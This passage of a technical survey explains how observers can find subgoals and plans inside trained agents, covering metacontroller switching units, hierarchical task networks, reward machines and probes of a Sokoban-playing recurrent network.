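where $o_{1:t}$ stands for the observations up to step $t$. The first term is the error in predicting the expert's action and the second is the error in predicting the next observation, with a weight of $\lambda$. For the grid world, the researchers used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For the ant, they used a recurrent network.

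### Finding the current subgoal

Both networks have a residual stream, a vector that each layer reads and adds to. The researchers trained a linear probe after each layer of the grid-world model to predict the expert's current subgoal from this vector. Accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the six layers. Random guessing among the four equally common subgoals would be right 25% of the time.

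A perfect score was impossible, because an expert's first moves towards one colour can be the same as its first moves towards another. In the corridor, suppose half the recorded agents take the key to the goal and the other half carry it to cell 3 and then bring it back to cell 1. Both groups first go left twice and right twice, so until they part in cell 3, no probe can do better than chance at telling which group an agent belongs to. In the grid world, the probes likewise gave more probability to the correct subgoal as the expert made more moves.

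The probes tested only for the current subgoal, so their success doesn't show that the model represents the rest of the task. The recordings are poorly suited to showing whether it does, because in the training tasks any pair of colours can be followed by either of two others, and the observations don't indicate which one comes next.

### Making the model pursue a subgoal

To test whether the model could act on a subgoal, Kobayashi and colleagues inserted a controller between two layers. With $e_{t,l}$ as the residual stream at step $t$ after layer $l$, the controller makes the change

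$$e_{t,l} \leftarrow e_{t,l} + U_t\,e_{t,l}$$

The matrix $U_t$ stays the same while the agent pursues one subgoal, but its effect varies from step to step because it multiplies the current activations.

In this stage, each subgoal had its own matrix. The researchers froze the sequence model and trained the matrices on recordings labelled with the true subgoals. On the test tasks, they switched the matrices on in the right order, again using the true labels. The model completed a high proportion of these tasks, although they were longer than any in its training and combined the subgoals in new ways.

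This worked best when the controller was near the middle of the network. The probes could decode the subgoal from the middle through to the last layer, although they did worse near the output in models trained for more than 100,000 steps. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the network needs several layers to turn a subgoal into an action. If so, a change near the output comes too late, because the earlier layers have already mostly determined the action.

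An observer who chose a layer by probe accuracy alone could therefore pick one where the subgoal is easy to read but changing it does little. If an intervention there failed, the observer might conclude that subgoals don't affect the agent's behavior, even though the same intervention a few layers earlier would have redirected it. Training probes and trying interventions at every layer is safer, because probe accuracy measures only how easily the subgoal can be read, and interventions are needed to test whether changing it alters behavior.

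The success of the controllers shows that the later layers can turn a suitable mid-layer signal into a whole stretch of purposeful behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the same signal when nobody intervenes, because the controllers are new matrices trained to produce the behaviour. The researchers did not take the direction found by a probe and change only that, as Rodrigues and Kang did with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

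### Learning the controllers without labels

For most agents, nobody has a list of true subgoals. The metacontroller has to find them from unlabelled recordings while the sequence model stays frozen. It describes each controller with a code $z_t$ of eight numbers, which it updates at every step:

$$\tilde z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_t,\Sigma_t), \qquad z_t = \beta_t \odot \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\odot z_{t-1}, \qquad U_t = f_{\text{hyp}}(z_t)$$

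An encoder proposes a new code $\tilde z_t$ by sampling from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\Sigma_t$. The switching unit outputs a value $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1. When $\beta_t$ is near 0, the old code stays, and when it is near 1, the proposal replaces it. A decoder, $f_{\text{hyp}}$, then converts the code into the matrix $U_t$.

During training, the encoder receives a summary of the whole recording, including what happens after step $t$, because the expert's early moves may not reveal its subgoal. In the corridor, the later steps show whether an agent in cell 1 is on its way to the goal or will turn back. The switching unit receives only past and present information, so it can also run while the agent is acting, when the future is unknown.

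The metacontroller's training loss is

$$\sum_t \Bigl[-\ln p(a_t|o_{1:t},z_{1:t}) + \alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\mathcal{N}(\mu_t,\Sigma_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term rewards codes that help the frozen model predict the expert's actions. The second measures how far the distribution of proposals is from a standard normal distribution, so it penalizes codes that carry information about the future, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of this penalty.

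Together, the parts function as an option without an initiation set. The code identifies the skill, the controlled network supplies its policy, and the switching unit ends it. Because the code is continuous rather than a whole number from a short list, an observer would have to group similar codes before counting how often the agent uses each skill. Suppose, for simplicity, that a code had one number, +1 for "fetch the key" and −1 for "go to the goal". A clean switch in cell 1 would change +1 to −1, but with $\beta_t = 0.5$ the result would be 0, which might stand for neither skill.

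The loss also limits the method, which can be expected to recover subgoals only where the recordings leave some doubt about what the expert will do next. If every recorded corridor agent fetched the key and then went to the goal, a well-trained sequence model could already predict every move. Codes could not improve its predictions, and the penalty would push them to carry no information. Nothing in the loss would then train the metacontroller to separate "fetch the key" from "go to the goal", even though a person would see two steps.

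### When the codes change

In the episodes that Kobayashi and colleagues plotted, $\beta_t$ stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped to nearly 1 when the expert changed subgoal. This is notable because nothing in the loss directly rewards rare or abrupt switches, and especially so for the ant, whose observations and actions are continuous. The researchers call the match essentially perfect. Their evidence is three plotted episodes from each environment and, in a further analysis, their own inspection of the switching patterns. They do not report how often switches matched true subgoal changes overall.

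A further analysis varied $\alpha$ and compared the information in the codes with the remaining prediction error. With a frozen model, solutions whose switches matched the subgoals had much lower error than solutions with slightly less information. A wide range of $\alpha$ therefore leads to the matching solutions, which helps an observer who has no labels for tuning $\alpha$.

When the researchers trained the sequence model and the metacontroller together, this pattern disappeared. For most values of $\alpha$, the metacontroller switched once, at the start, and kept the same code for the whole episode. A log looks the same when a single option takes over in the option-critic. Joint training still minimised its loss, so nobody could have told from the loss that the codes had stopped corresponding to subgoals.

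A likely explanation is that a trainable network can learn to expand one code into an entire route, while a frozen network responds only to signals that its layers can already turn into behaviour.

The sequence model developed usable subgoal representations even when the experts sometimes made random moves, but the metacontroller found the skills more easily from clean, nearly optimal recordings. Recordings of an unskilled agent might therefore give poor codes even when the network represents the subgoals.

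### What a code makes the ant do

Good timing doesn't establish what each code means, so the researchers let the ant act with randomly sampled codes and noted which one was active when it reached a given colour. They then inserted that code in new layouts and forced a switch at step 30, when the ant might already be heading elsewhere.

The ant reached the chosen colour in 36% of attempts, up from 23%. In another test, inserting the code for colour 1 just after the ant had reached colour 0, a sequence that never occurs in the training tasks, raised the success rate from 10% to 24%.

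These codes clearly influence the ant's destination, but most attempts still failed. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that they had collected the codes by noisy sampling in other layouts, and that the recorded experts rarely turned back from one colour to seek another. Better-chosen codes might succeed more often. On this evidence, the code for "go to blue" makes the ant more likely to reach blue, but an observer who sees the code can't count on the ant getting there.

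When the encoder has access to the whole episode, its codes describe in hindsight what the expert was doing, not a plan that the sequence model held at the start. To predict the agent's next step, an observer needs a part of the agent that chooses codes using only past and present information.

### Reinforcement learning over the codes

In the next experiment, which the researchers call internal reinforcement learning, a new policy replaces the encoder and picks a code based on the activations so far. Everything else stays fixed. The controlled model acts on that code until the switching unit's output passes a threshold, and then the policy picks again. If the switches match the subgoals, the policy makes about six choices in the grid-world test instead of one for every move.

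The agent receives a reward of 1 only after completing the whole sequence. When the pretrained model samples its actions one at a time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. The learning algorithm, a relative of the GRPO method used on language models, compares the reward $R(\tau)$ of each attempt with the average $\bar R$ of its batch:

$$A_\tau = \frac{R(\tau)-\bar R}{\sigma_R+\delta}$$

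Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $\delta$ is a small constant. If every attempt in a batch fails, $A_\tau$ is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing. Internal reinforcement learning in the grid world used batches of 1,024 attempts. At a success rate of one in a million, about one such batch in a thousand would contain a success.

Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments. Four other methods failed to learn within a million episodes:

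| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | learns over single actions |
| Forced switching | picks a new code at every step |
| Joint training | uses a metacontroller trained together with the sequence model |
| CompILE | finds segments from raw observations instead of activations |

CompILE, introduced in 2019, also divides unlabelled recordings into segments and gives each segment a code. Kobayashi and colleagues adapted it to their own architecture, so the original version may not fail as theirs did.

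The paper plots the final success rates but doesn't give the numbers. The curves show the median of 30 runs. The ant's curves show success relative to an expert that completes 70% of the test tasks, so a value of 1 would mean success in about 70% of attempts. For every method, the researchers chose the settings that gave the best results on the test task.

The agent that was forced to switch codes at every step succeeded fairly often at the start, so sampling codes was already a better way to explore than sampling actions. But it did not improve. When an agent makes a new choice at every step, a single reward at the end gives little information about which choices were good. The codes became useful for learning only when the agent held each one for several steps.

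After this training, an observer can log a code and a time for each switch between skills. As with other options-based agents, the log does not include the skills the agent will use later.

### From coloured cells to language models

Both environments are small, and the researchers built them from discrete subgoals, so they had true labels to check the switching times against. In a task without clear divisions, the metacontroller might still switch sharply, and an observer would have nothing to compare the switches with. Kobayashi and colleagues ask for caution about the size of their advantage in such a controlled setting, and they leave large language models to future work.

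Independent confirmation is limited so far. An open-source implementation on PyPI, *metacontroller pytorch*, credits a contributor with reproducing the readable division into segments in BabyAI, a different grid world, but reports no success rates for internal reinforcement learning.

Other work from 2026 looked for similar switches in language models but did not test the metacontroller. In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) studied models that produce several items from one category before moving to another. Activations for the label of the next category, such as "water", rose in the middle layers before the switch. Steering the activations along directions linked to switching made the models switch more or less often. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) treats a model's written reasoning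 as a series of hidden states, each lasting several sentences, and tries to identify them from the activations at the end of each sentence.

The best-known evidence that a language model prepares for a later word comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. In an example from TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the first line ended in "grab it", and the model's activations represented "rabbit" at the line break, before it wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word at the line break and inserted another, the second line ended differently. The same change at other positions in the text had no effect.

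This plan has a target and a lead-up, as Hanna and Ameisen require, but it covers only one line and has no series of subgoals. An observer can also be wrong about the plan's position. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested three families of open models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could decode the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and more easily in larger models. But when they replaced those activations, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on them.

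The other models may still prepare their rhymes somewhere else. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering can change the rhyme across many models. In most open models of up to 30 billion parameters, steering appears to work at the last word of the first line.

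## Connecting a hierarchical task network to learned skills

A person can read a hierarchical task network (HTN) without training probes, but a designer still has to connect its task names, such as "fetch the key", to the agent's learned skills.

### Tasks, methods and operators

*Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) defines an HTN planning problem by a list of tasks, a current state, a set of methods and a set of operators. The state is a set of facts, such as "the agent is in cell 3". The agent can carry out a primitive task directly, but it has to break a compound task into smaller ones.

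Each primitive task has an operator, which consists of preconditions, an add-list of facts that become true and a delete-list of facts that stop being true. Applying the operator to a state $s$ gives

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{delete}) \cup \text{add}$$

A method gives one permitted way to break down a compound task. It has conditions under which it applies and a list of subtasks. The planner starts with an empty plan and works through the task list as follows:

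1. Take the first task on the list.
2. If it is compound, find a method whose conditions hold in the current state and replace the task with the method's subtasks. The state doesn't change.
3. If it is primitive and its preconditions hold, apply its operator to the state and move the task to the end of the plan.
4. If nothing applies, go back to the last choice and try another method.
5. Stop when the list is empty.

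The planner's choices form a decomposition tree. The original task is at the top, each task's subtasks are below it, and the primitive tasks at the bottom make up the plan.

In this version, the subtasks of a method have a fixed order. More general task networks use ordering constraints, which require some subtasks to come before others but leave the order otherwise unspecified. For a door with two locks, a method could require the agent to fetch both keys, in either order, before trying the door.

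### The corridor as a task network

The corridor needs three compound tasks and two primitive ones, "step left" and "step right". These are the methods, with $d$ as the number of the destination cell:

| Task | Condition | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | the agent has the key | walk to cell 7 |
| Reach the goal | the agent does not have the key | fetch the key, walk to cell 7 |
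| Fetch the key | none | walk to cell 1 |
| Walk to cell $d$ | the agent is in cell $d$ | none |
| Walk to cell $d$ | cell $d$ is to the right | step right, walk to cell $d$ |
| Walk to cell $d$ | cell $d$ is to the left | step left, walk to cell $d$ |

Stepping left from cell 2 deletes "in cell 2" and adds "in cell 1" and "has the key". "Has the key" is a precondition for stepping right from cell 4, because that step leads through the door.

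From cell 3 without the key, the planner produces this tree:

```
reach the goal  (the agent does not have the key)
├── fetch the key
│   └── walk to cell 1
│       ├── step left   3 → 2
│       └── step left   2 → 1, picks up the key
└── walk to cell 7
    ├── step right  1 → 2
    ├── step right  2 → 3
    ├── step right  3 → 4
    ├── step right  4 → 5, through the door
    ├── step right  5 → 6
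    └── step right  6 → 7
```

Strictly, each walk consists of one step and a shorter walk, but the tree is easier to read with the steps side by side.

After the planner's first expansion, its task list is "fetch the key, walk to cell 7", so an observer can see the second part of the plan before the agent moves. With an options-based agent, the observer needed an option model to predict that part.

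The conditions also show why the agent goes left. If the two methods for reaching the goal had no conditions, the planner might first try walking right, fail to pass cell 4 and backtrack to the other method. The final plan would be the same, but its tree would not show the missing key.

### Prescribed ways and goals

A goal describes only a result, while a task also limits how the agent may achieve it. For example, the agent can reach the goal in ten moves by stepping right to cell 4, turning round, fetching the key and then walking to cell 7. But no decomposition of the task "reach the goal" produces this route, because "walk" allows only steps towards the destination.

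*Cost-Optimal Algorithms for Planning with Procedural Control Knowledge* (2016) studies a related kind of network, whose methods break goals into subgoals. It points out that a method's subgoals become necessary only once the planner commits to that method. If the corridor had a second method that broke down the door, "has the key" would be necessary for plans that use the first method but not for reaching the goal in general.

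A task's name can also be wrong. In a standard HTN, the methods alone define what a compound task means, so someone could write a method for "fetch the key" that walks to cell 2 and stops. To catch this, designers can use annotated tasks, which state the effects a task should have. The planner in *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) adds a verifier task after each set of subtasks. The verifier has no effects of its own, and its preconditions are the effects in the annotation. The faulty method would fail at the verifier in cell 2 instead of later at the door, where the cause would be harder to see.

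### Writing the hierarchy by hand

Researchers have joined hierarchies like this one to learning in several ways, which differ mainly in what people have to supply:

| Approach | People supply | Algorithms learn |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten hierarchy | tasks and their breakdown | skills, and any choices left open |
| Symbolic options | facts and a way to detect them | models of actions, and skills |
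| Hierarchies of reward machines | events, a way to detect them, and tasks | the structure of each task, and skills |
| Methods from solved problems | facts and operators | methods |

Parr and Russell introduced hierarchies of abstract machines in 1997. Each machine is a small program that can take an action, call another machine, stop, or reach a choice point. The agent learns only what to do at the choice points. A machine for the corridor could specify "go left until you have the key, then go right", which leaves nothing to learn. If the machine specified only "walk", with a choice point between left and right in each cell, the agent would have to learn the route.

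In 2000, Dietterich published MAXQ, which starts from a handwritten graph of subtasks. In his taxi example, "get the passenger" and "deliver the passenger" both use a subtask for driving to a given place. MAXQ splits the value of choosing subtask $a$ while working on task $i$ into two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

$V(a,s)$ is the reward the agent expects to collect during subtask $a$, and $C(i,s,a)$ is the discounted reward it expects afterwards while finishing task $i$. For "fetch the key" in cell 3, $V$ is 0 and $C$ is 0.478. For "walk to cell 7" from cell 1 with the key, $V$ is 0.59 and $C$ is 0. An observer can see from these numbers that the agent fetches the key only for the reward that comes later, which the total value alone would not show.

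Training each subtask separately can produce a poor overall plan even if every skill does its own subtask well. Suppose the agent starts in cell 2 and there is a second key in cell 4. A "fetch the key" skill that learned to be as quick as possible goes to the key in cell 1, one move away. The complete route then takes seven moves, although using the key in cell 4 would take five. Inspecting the tree and testing each skill on its own task would not reveal the problem.

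Writing a hierarchy also requires knowing the problem well. Klissarov and colleagues note that a good hierarchy can make learning much easier, while a poorly matched one can slow it down or lead to very bad exploration.

### Learning symbolic options

Zhuo, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Creativity of AI*, ask people for less. Their agent receives a list of possible facts and a function $F$ that converts an observation, such as a game screen, into the facts that are true. It then learns in a loop:

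1. The agent acts randomly until the set of facts changes, and records the facts before and after ($s_1$ and $s_2$) and the reward.
2. It turns each recorded change into an action model. The facts in $s_1$ become the preconditions, $s_2 \setminus s_1$ becomes the add-list, and $s_1 \setminus s_2$ becomes the delete-list.
3. A planner looks for a sequence of action models with a higher total reward than the last plan.
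4. The agent assigns a symbolic option to each action model and trains it by reinforcement learning to produce the change. The option ends when $F$ reports the right effects.

To encourage practice, the planner adds a bonus of $c(1-\text{success rate})$ to the reward of the action model the agent is currently exploring, where $c$ is a constant.

If the corridor's facts were "has the key" and "at the goal", the agent could discover two changes, gaining the key and then reaching the goal. The planner would join them into the two-step plan a person would write.

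The hardest test was the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player earns 100 points for a key and 300 for opening a door. The facts covered four locations and the key. The agent reached the full 400 points after about 0.7 million samples, while two other hierarchical agents, one of which used hand-written action models, needed more than 1.5 million. The new agent was slower to get the key at first because it also practised skills that it didn't need for getting the key.

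It learned 11 action models but only seven options, because the agent used several options both before and after it had the key. To tell those situations apart, an observer should log the action model as well as the option. The action models are also a safer guide to when an option can start. According to the paper, when two action models share an option, the option takes on the preconditions of both. Taken literally, this means that an option that works both with and without the key could never start, so the implementation presumably treats the preconditions as alternatives.

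Zhuo and colleagues also describe a version that takes a list of tasks, learns HTN methods from the agent's exploration, and uses an HTN planner instead of the ordinary one. They write that this version does much better in large environments, but they report results only for the version without a task network. The Montezuma figures are therefore evidence for learning symbolic options, but not for learning the hierarchy above them.

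### Hierarchies of reward machines

A reward machine describes a task as a set of states joined by arrows. Each arrow has a condition on events, such as "the agent is at the workbench", and a reward. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023), an arrow can also call another machine, which must finish before the first one continues. For example, a machine for making a book calls machines for making paper and leather, in either order. A call stack records where each machine should resume. Unlike the "walk" task in the corridor, a machine cannot call itself.

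The agent learns an option for each arrow. Some options choose moves until an event occurs, and others choose among the options of a called machine.

To learn the machines themselves, the algorithm needs the possible events, a labelling function that detects them, several layouts of the environment, and a set of tasks, each with its level. It starts with the simplest tasks. Whenever the current machine misclassifies an episode as successful, failed or unfinished, a logic-learning program called ILASP searches for a machine that fits all the recorded traces. The algorithm adds a state only when no smaller machine fits. Harder tasks can then call the machines already learned.

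Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested this in CraftWorld, a grid with materials and tools, and WaterWorld, where the agent has to touch moving balls in a given colour order. Learning all the machines took 17 to 27 minutes in CraftWorld, depending on the layout, and about a minute or less in WaterWorld.

For a CraftWorld task of making a bucket and filling it with milk, learning the top machine took 1.5 seconds when it could call the bucket machine. The same algorithm took 3.2 seconds to learn a single flat machine, and three other algorithms took between 17.1 and 347.5 seconds. One of those three produced a machine with about 13 states and 93 arrows, although four states and three arrows are enough, and an observer would have trouble recognizing the task from it. For harder tasks, such as the book, learning a useful flat machine was infeasible, while the hierarchical version took at most a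 few minutes.

Reusing skills also helped the agent find its first successes. In a layout with four rooms and lava, exploring by single moves took 128 times as many episodes to collect enough successful examples of the milk task as exploring with reused skills. But having more machines to call slowed learning. When the researchers limited the choice to machines that the task needed, learning in CraftWorld was five to seven times faster.

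A reward machine can leave out steps that a plan needs. Suppose the corridor's events are "key" and "goal". In every successful episode the agent gets the key first, but "goal" alone separates successful episodes from unfinished ones. The smallest machine that fits has a single arrow to success, labelled "goal", and omits the key. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues warn that learning the smallest machine can generalise too far when some events depend on earlier ones, as they do here. The machine would correctly describe what earns the reward, but an observer could not use it to predict that the agent will go left.

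The machine's state shows what has happened, which may differ from what the agent is trying to do. For example, an agent on its way to make paper may come across the first material for leather. The leather machine then starts, and the agent has to interrupt its option. An observer should therefore log both the machine's state and the running option. Abstract machines don't have this separation, because the machine itself directs the agent.

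### Learning methods from solved problems

If the operators are known, an algorithm can learn HTN methods by working backwards through a solution. This is called goal regression. With $g_i$ as the facts required after action $i$, the facts required before it are

$$g_{i-1} = (g_i \setminus \text{add}_i) \cup \text{pre}_i$$

In the corridor, "fetch the key" must end with "has the key". The last step of the solution adds this fact and requires "in cell 2". The step before it adds "in cell 2" and requires "in cell 3". The learned method is therefore to step left twice from cell 3. Replacing the cell numbers with variables makes the method apply to any key two cells away, provided the facts include the key's location and which cells are neighbours.

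HTN-MAKER (2008) learns methods from a set of operators, solved problems and annotated tasks. It replays each solution, finds stretches that accomplish one of the tasks, and uses regression to find the conditions and subtasks of a method. A method can use earlier methods as subtasks. HTN-MAKER considers every stretch of a solution, whereas the later version in *Teaching an HTN Learner* (Li, Roberts and colleagues) learns from a curriculum, a series of examples in a meaningful order.

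Both still need someone to write the annotated tasks. *Automatically Learning HTN Methods from Landmarks* (Li, Nau and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement with an algorithm called CURRICULAMA. A landmark is a fact that is true at some point in every solution to a problem. CURRICULAMA finds the landmarks, puts them in order, and uses an ordinary planner to get from each one to the next. Every landmark becomes an annotated task. For each task, the algorithm first learns from the last action before the landmark, then from the last two actions, and so on back to the start.

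In the example, the goal is to clear the bottom block in a stack of four. The landmarks are clearing the third block, then the second and finally the bottom one. CURRICULAMA makes nine lessons from the five-action solution.

In the corridor, "has the key" is a landmark because the operator for entering the door requires it. CURRICULAMA would therefore include the key, which the smallest reward machine left out. But the agent also has to pass through every cell between the key and the goal, so the algorithm would create tasks such as "be in cell 2", which would clutter the plan.

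Li and colleagues compared CURRICULAMA with HTN-MAKER in five standard planning domains, with 150 training problems and 50 test problems in each. The share of test problems solved rose at a similar rate for both, and CURRICULAMA took only 0.2 to 0.8 seconds longer per problem. In three domains, the number of methods was still rising after 150 problems, so an observer who wanted to read them all would have more and more to read. Li and colleagues also proved that the methods learned from a problem can solve that problem, but the proof does not cover other problems.

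More recent systems get their solutions from a language model. When the planner in *ChatHTN* has no method for a task, it queries ChatGPT for a list of primitive tasks and checks the result with a verifier. Xu and Muñoz-Avila extended it to learn a general method from each answer that passes. They tested it on package delivery and search-and-rescue problems with GPT-4-turbo, already an old model in 2025. They started with a complete set of handwritten methods and removed one at a time. Learning reduced the number of calls to the model, and the planner solved at least as many problems as without it. Success was low when the missing method was at the top of the hierarchy, because the language model then had to write the whole plan.

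The learned methods were fixed lists of actions, so a method learned in a place with two survivors could not be used to rescue three. The key method has the same problem because it steps left exactly twice, while the handwritten "walk" can cover any distance.

*Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2026) later reported a system whose learned methods can include compound subtasks. A language model first solves very small problems. For each one, it lists the actions, the compound tasks, and the stretch of actions that accomplishes each compound task. A symbolic check confirms that the actions are possible and accomplish the top-level task. The system then arranges the tasks into a curriculum, starting with the lowest-level ones.

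The tests covered four domains. Training problems had around 50 facts or fewer, and the largest test problems had between 608 and 2,082. Without a curriculum, the planner failed on medium and large problems in a factory domain and in a version of package delivery with meaningless names, because it reached the limit of 30 calls to the language model. With the curriculum, it could reuse methods from the small problems. In the two simpler domains, the curriculum used more tokens than it saved. A curriculum written by experts was better still, since the planner then needed no further calls.

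All these experiments use symbolic planning domains, where every action has exactly the effects its operator lists. When a robot tries to pick up a key, the action may not have those effects. To use learned methods with a trained agent, a designer has to attach a skill to each primitive task, and the results above do not measure how well that works.

### What the log reveals about a skill

Suppose the corridor's designer replaces the handwritten "walk" with a learned skill. The tree then ends at "walk to cell 1" and "walk to cell 7", which become primitive tasks with their own operators, and the skill chooses the steps. A useful log contains the following for every call:

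- the facts before and after the skill ran
- the tasks above it in the tree, and the method and condition that the planner used for each
- the effects that its operator predicted
- the original observations and moves

The first call would appear as "reach the goal, fetch the key, walk to cell 1", with the condition "the agent does not have the key". This explains why the planner called the skill, which an option identifier alone would not, but it doesn't explain why the skill chose a particular move.

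To rely on the entry as a description of behaviour, an observer has to test the skill against its operator by starting the skill in many states that meet the preconditions and counting how often it ends with the predicted facts. These states should include some that the agent rarely visits during successful episodes. A planner's verifiers check the effects that the operators predict, not what the skills do, so their guarantee depends on this test.

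A skill can pass this test and still break the rules of the task. Suppose "walk to cell 1" sometimes starts with a step to the right, which the handwritten method does not allow. The skill still ends in cell 1 with the key, so its effects are correct. The observer can find the forbidden step only by comparing the individual moves with the method.

Small failure rates add up over a plan. In Zhuo and colleagues' agent, an action model counted as ready when it succeeded 95% of the time, and the best route through the Montezuma room uses six of these models. If each succeeded at that rate and failures were independent, the whole plan would succeed about 74% of the time.

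### When the agent's facts are wrong

The facts in a log come from a function such as $F$, or from the labelling function of a reward machine. Zhuo et al. and Furelos-Blanco et al. both assume that this function is given and correct. On a real robot, this function would often be a trained classifier that makes mistakes.

Suppose $F$ reports that the agent has the key when it doesn't. The planner then chooses the method for an agent with the key. With single steps as the primitive tasks, the log would look like this:

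| True state | Reported facts | Call | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| cell 3, no key | cell 3, has the key | step right | cell 4, as predicted |
| cell 4, no key | cell 4, has the key | step right | cell 4, predicted cell 5 |
| cell 4, no key | cell 4, has the key | step right | cell 4, predicted cell 5 |

An observer would not have the first column. In the other columns, every decision follows from the reported facts, so the failure seems to lie in "step right" or the door. The observer might therefore retrain a skill that already works.

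The error is easier to find if it begins during the episode. Suppose $F$ correctly reports no key in cell 3, but reports a key after the agent steps left into cell 2. The operator for that step adds only "in cell 2", so nothing in the log explains the key. An observer can search for such errors automatically by applying each operator to the facts before a call and comparing the result with the facts reported afterwards. If $F$ is wrong from the start, there is no unexplained change, and the observer has to compare the first facts with the original observation.

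The log looks different if $F$ fails to report a key that the agent has. An agent that chooses its method again after every step might pick up the key, walk back to cell 3, and return to cell 1 when $F$ stops reporting the key. The repeated calls to "fetch the key" would look like indecision, although the planner is responding correctly to the facts it receives.

A brief labelling error can have a lasting effect on a reward machine. For example, if a machine requires the key and then the goal, a false "key" event moves it to its next state, and it stays there even if the labelling function is correct from then on. An agent that recomputes its facts at every step can recover when the next observation is correct.

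Errors during training are harder to notice because the agent may learn to produce them. In Zhuo and colleagues' system, an option ends and earns its training reward when $F$ reports the right effects. If $F$ always reported a key in cell 2, the "fetch the key" option would learn to go to cell 2 and stop there. Its log would show a 100% success rate, with every predicted effect in place, but the agent still couldn't open the door. Checking the log for internal consistency cannot reveal this, so the observer has to compare $F$ with the true state in a sample of situations, including the states in which each skill usually ends.

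## Finding a plan in an agent that has no planning module

An agent without a planning module may still learn to plan. An observer then has to find out where the plan is and what form it takes. Three studies have tried this with networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, the agent must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid with walls. Moving into a box pushes it one square further, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. If the corner is not a target, that one push makes the level impossible to finish. The agent receives 1 for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount at every step.

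Guez and colleagues introduced the network in 2019 and called it DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a recurrent network that carries memory from one step to the next. In a ConvLSTM, this memory is a stack of grids, called channels, and small convolutions update it. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers with 32 channels each. It runs all the layers three times before every move, and each run is called a tick. Every square of the board has a matching position in each channel.

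In each layer, convolutions compute four grids, $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$, from the board, the layer below and the layer's own previous output. The layer then updates its cell state $c$ and its output, the hidden state $h$:

$$c_n = f_n \odot c_{n-1} + i_n \odot j_n, \qquad h_n = o_n \odot \tanh(c_n)$$

Here $f$ sets how much of the old cell state remains, the product of $i$ and $j$ adds new information, and $o$ controls what the layer passes on. Two more layers turn the last hidden state into a move.

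Like the VI module, DRC applies the same small kernels repeatedly. But it has no reward map or value map, and nothing makes its updates pick the best action. It is also model-free, meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting how the board will change.

### Extra computation before the first move

The early evidence for planning in DRC came from its behaviour. Guez and colleagues found that it learned from relatively little data, could solve levels with more boxes than it had trained on, and solved more levels if it had to stand still for a few steps at the start. During these "thinking steps", the network's moves have no effect, so it receives the same observation repeatedly while it keeps updating its memory.

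Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and repeated the test in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. Levels with longer solutions benefited more. In levels where placing the first box can block the rest of the solution, the network normally pushed that box onto a target about four steps too early. Six thinking steps prevented this mistake.

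The agent also sometimes walked in a circle before making an irreversible push. The plan the researchers decoded from its activations changed 60% faster during these cycles than at other times. When they trained the agent with a small bonus for standing still, it stood still for more of its cycle steps, while the total number of cycle steps stayed the same. The walking therefore seems to give the network time to compute, though someone who saw only the moves might think the agent was lost.

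This behaviour is consistent with planning but does not establish it, because a network that relied on complicated rules of thumb might also do better with more computation. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for a plan inside a DRC that they had trained to solve 97.3% of unseen levels.

### Choosing concepts and probing for them

Bush and colleagues first had to guess the form of the plan. In Sokoban, what happens to a square depends on its neighbours, so they guessed that the network might plan square by square. They chose two concepts:

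- The agent's approach direction is the side from which the agent will next enter the square, or "never" if it won't enter it again.
- The box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't do so again.

The correct labels depend on what the agent does in the rest of the episode, so the researchers had to run each episode to the end before labelling its steps.

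In the corridor with the key and the door, the map at the start shows that the agent will next enter cells 1 and 2 from the right and cells 3 to 7 from the left. It therefore leads from cell 3 to both cell 2 and cell 4. It omits the return from cell 1 to cell 2 because each label records only the next visit to a cell. An observer could see every cell on the route but would need to know about the key to put them in order.

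Bush and colleagues' smallest probes each took the 32 numbers in one layer's cell state at one position and computed a score for each of the five labels, using only 160 weights. Larger probes took the surrounding 3×3 patch. As a control, they trained the same kinds of probe on the raw board. If these had done equally well, the labels might have been easy to infer from the board, and the probes' accuracy would have been weak evidence about the network.

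They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of a label and is usually right when it reports one. Most squares have the label "never", so they averaged the F1 scores of the five labels to keep a probe from scoring well by always giving that answer. These are the averages for the second layer and for the raw board:

| Input to the probe | Agent's approach | Box push |
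|---|---|---|
| One position in the cell state | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 3×3 patch of the cell state | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| One square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3×3 patch of the raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |

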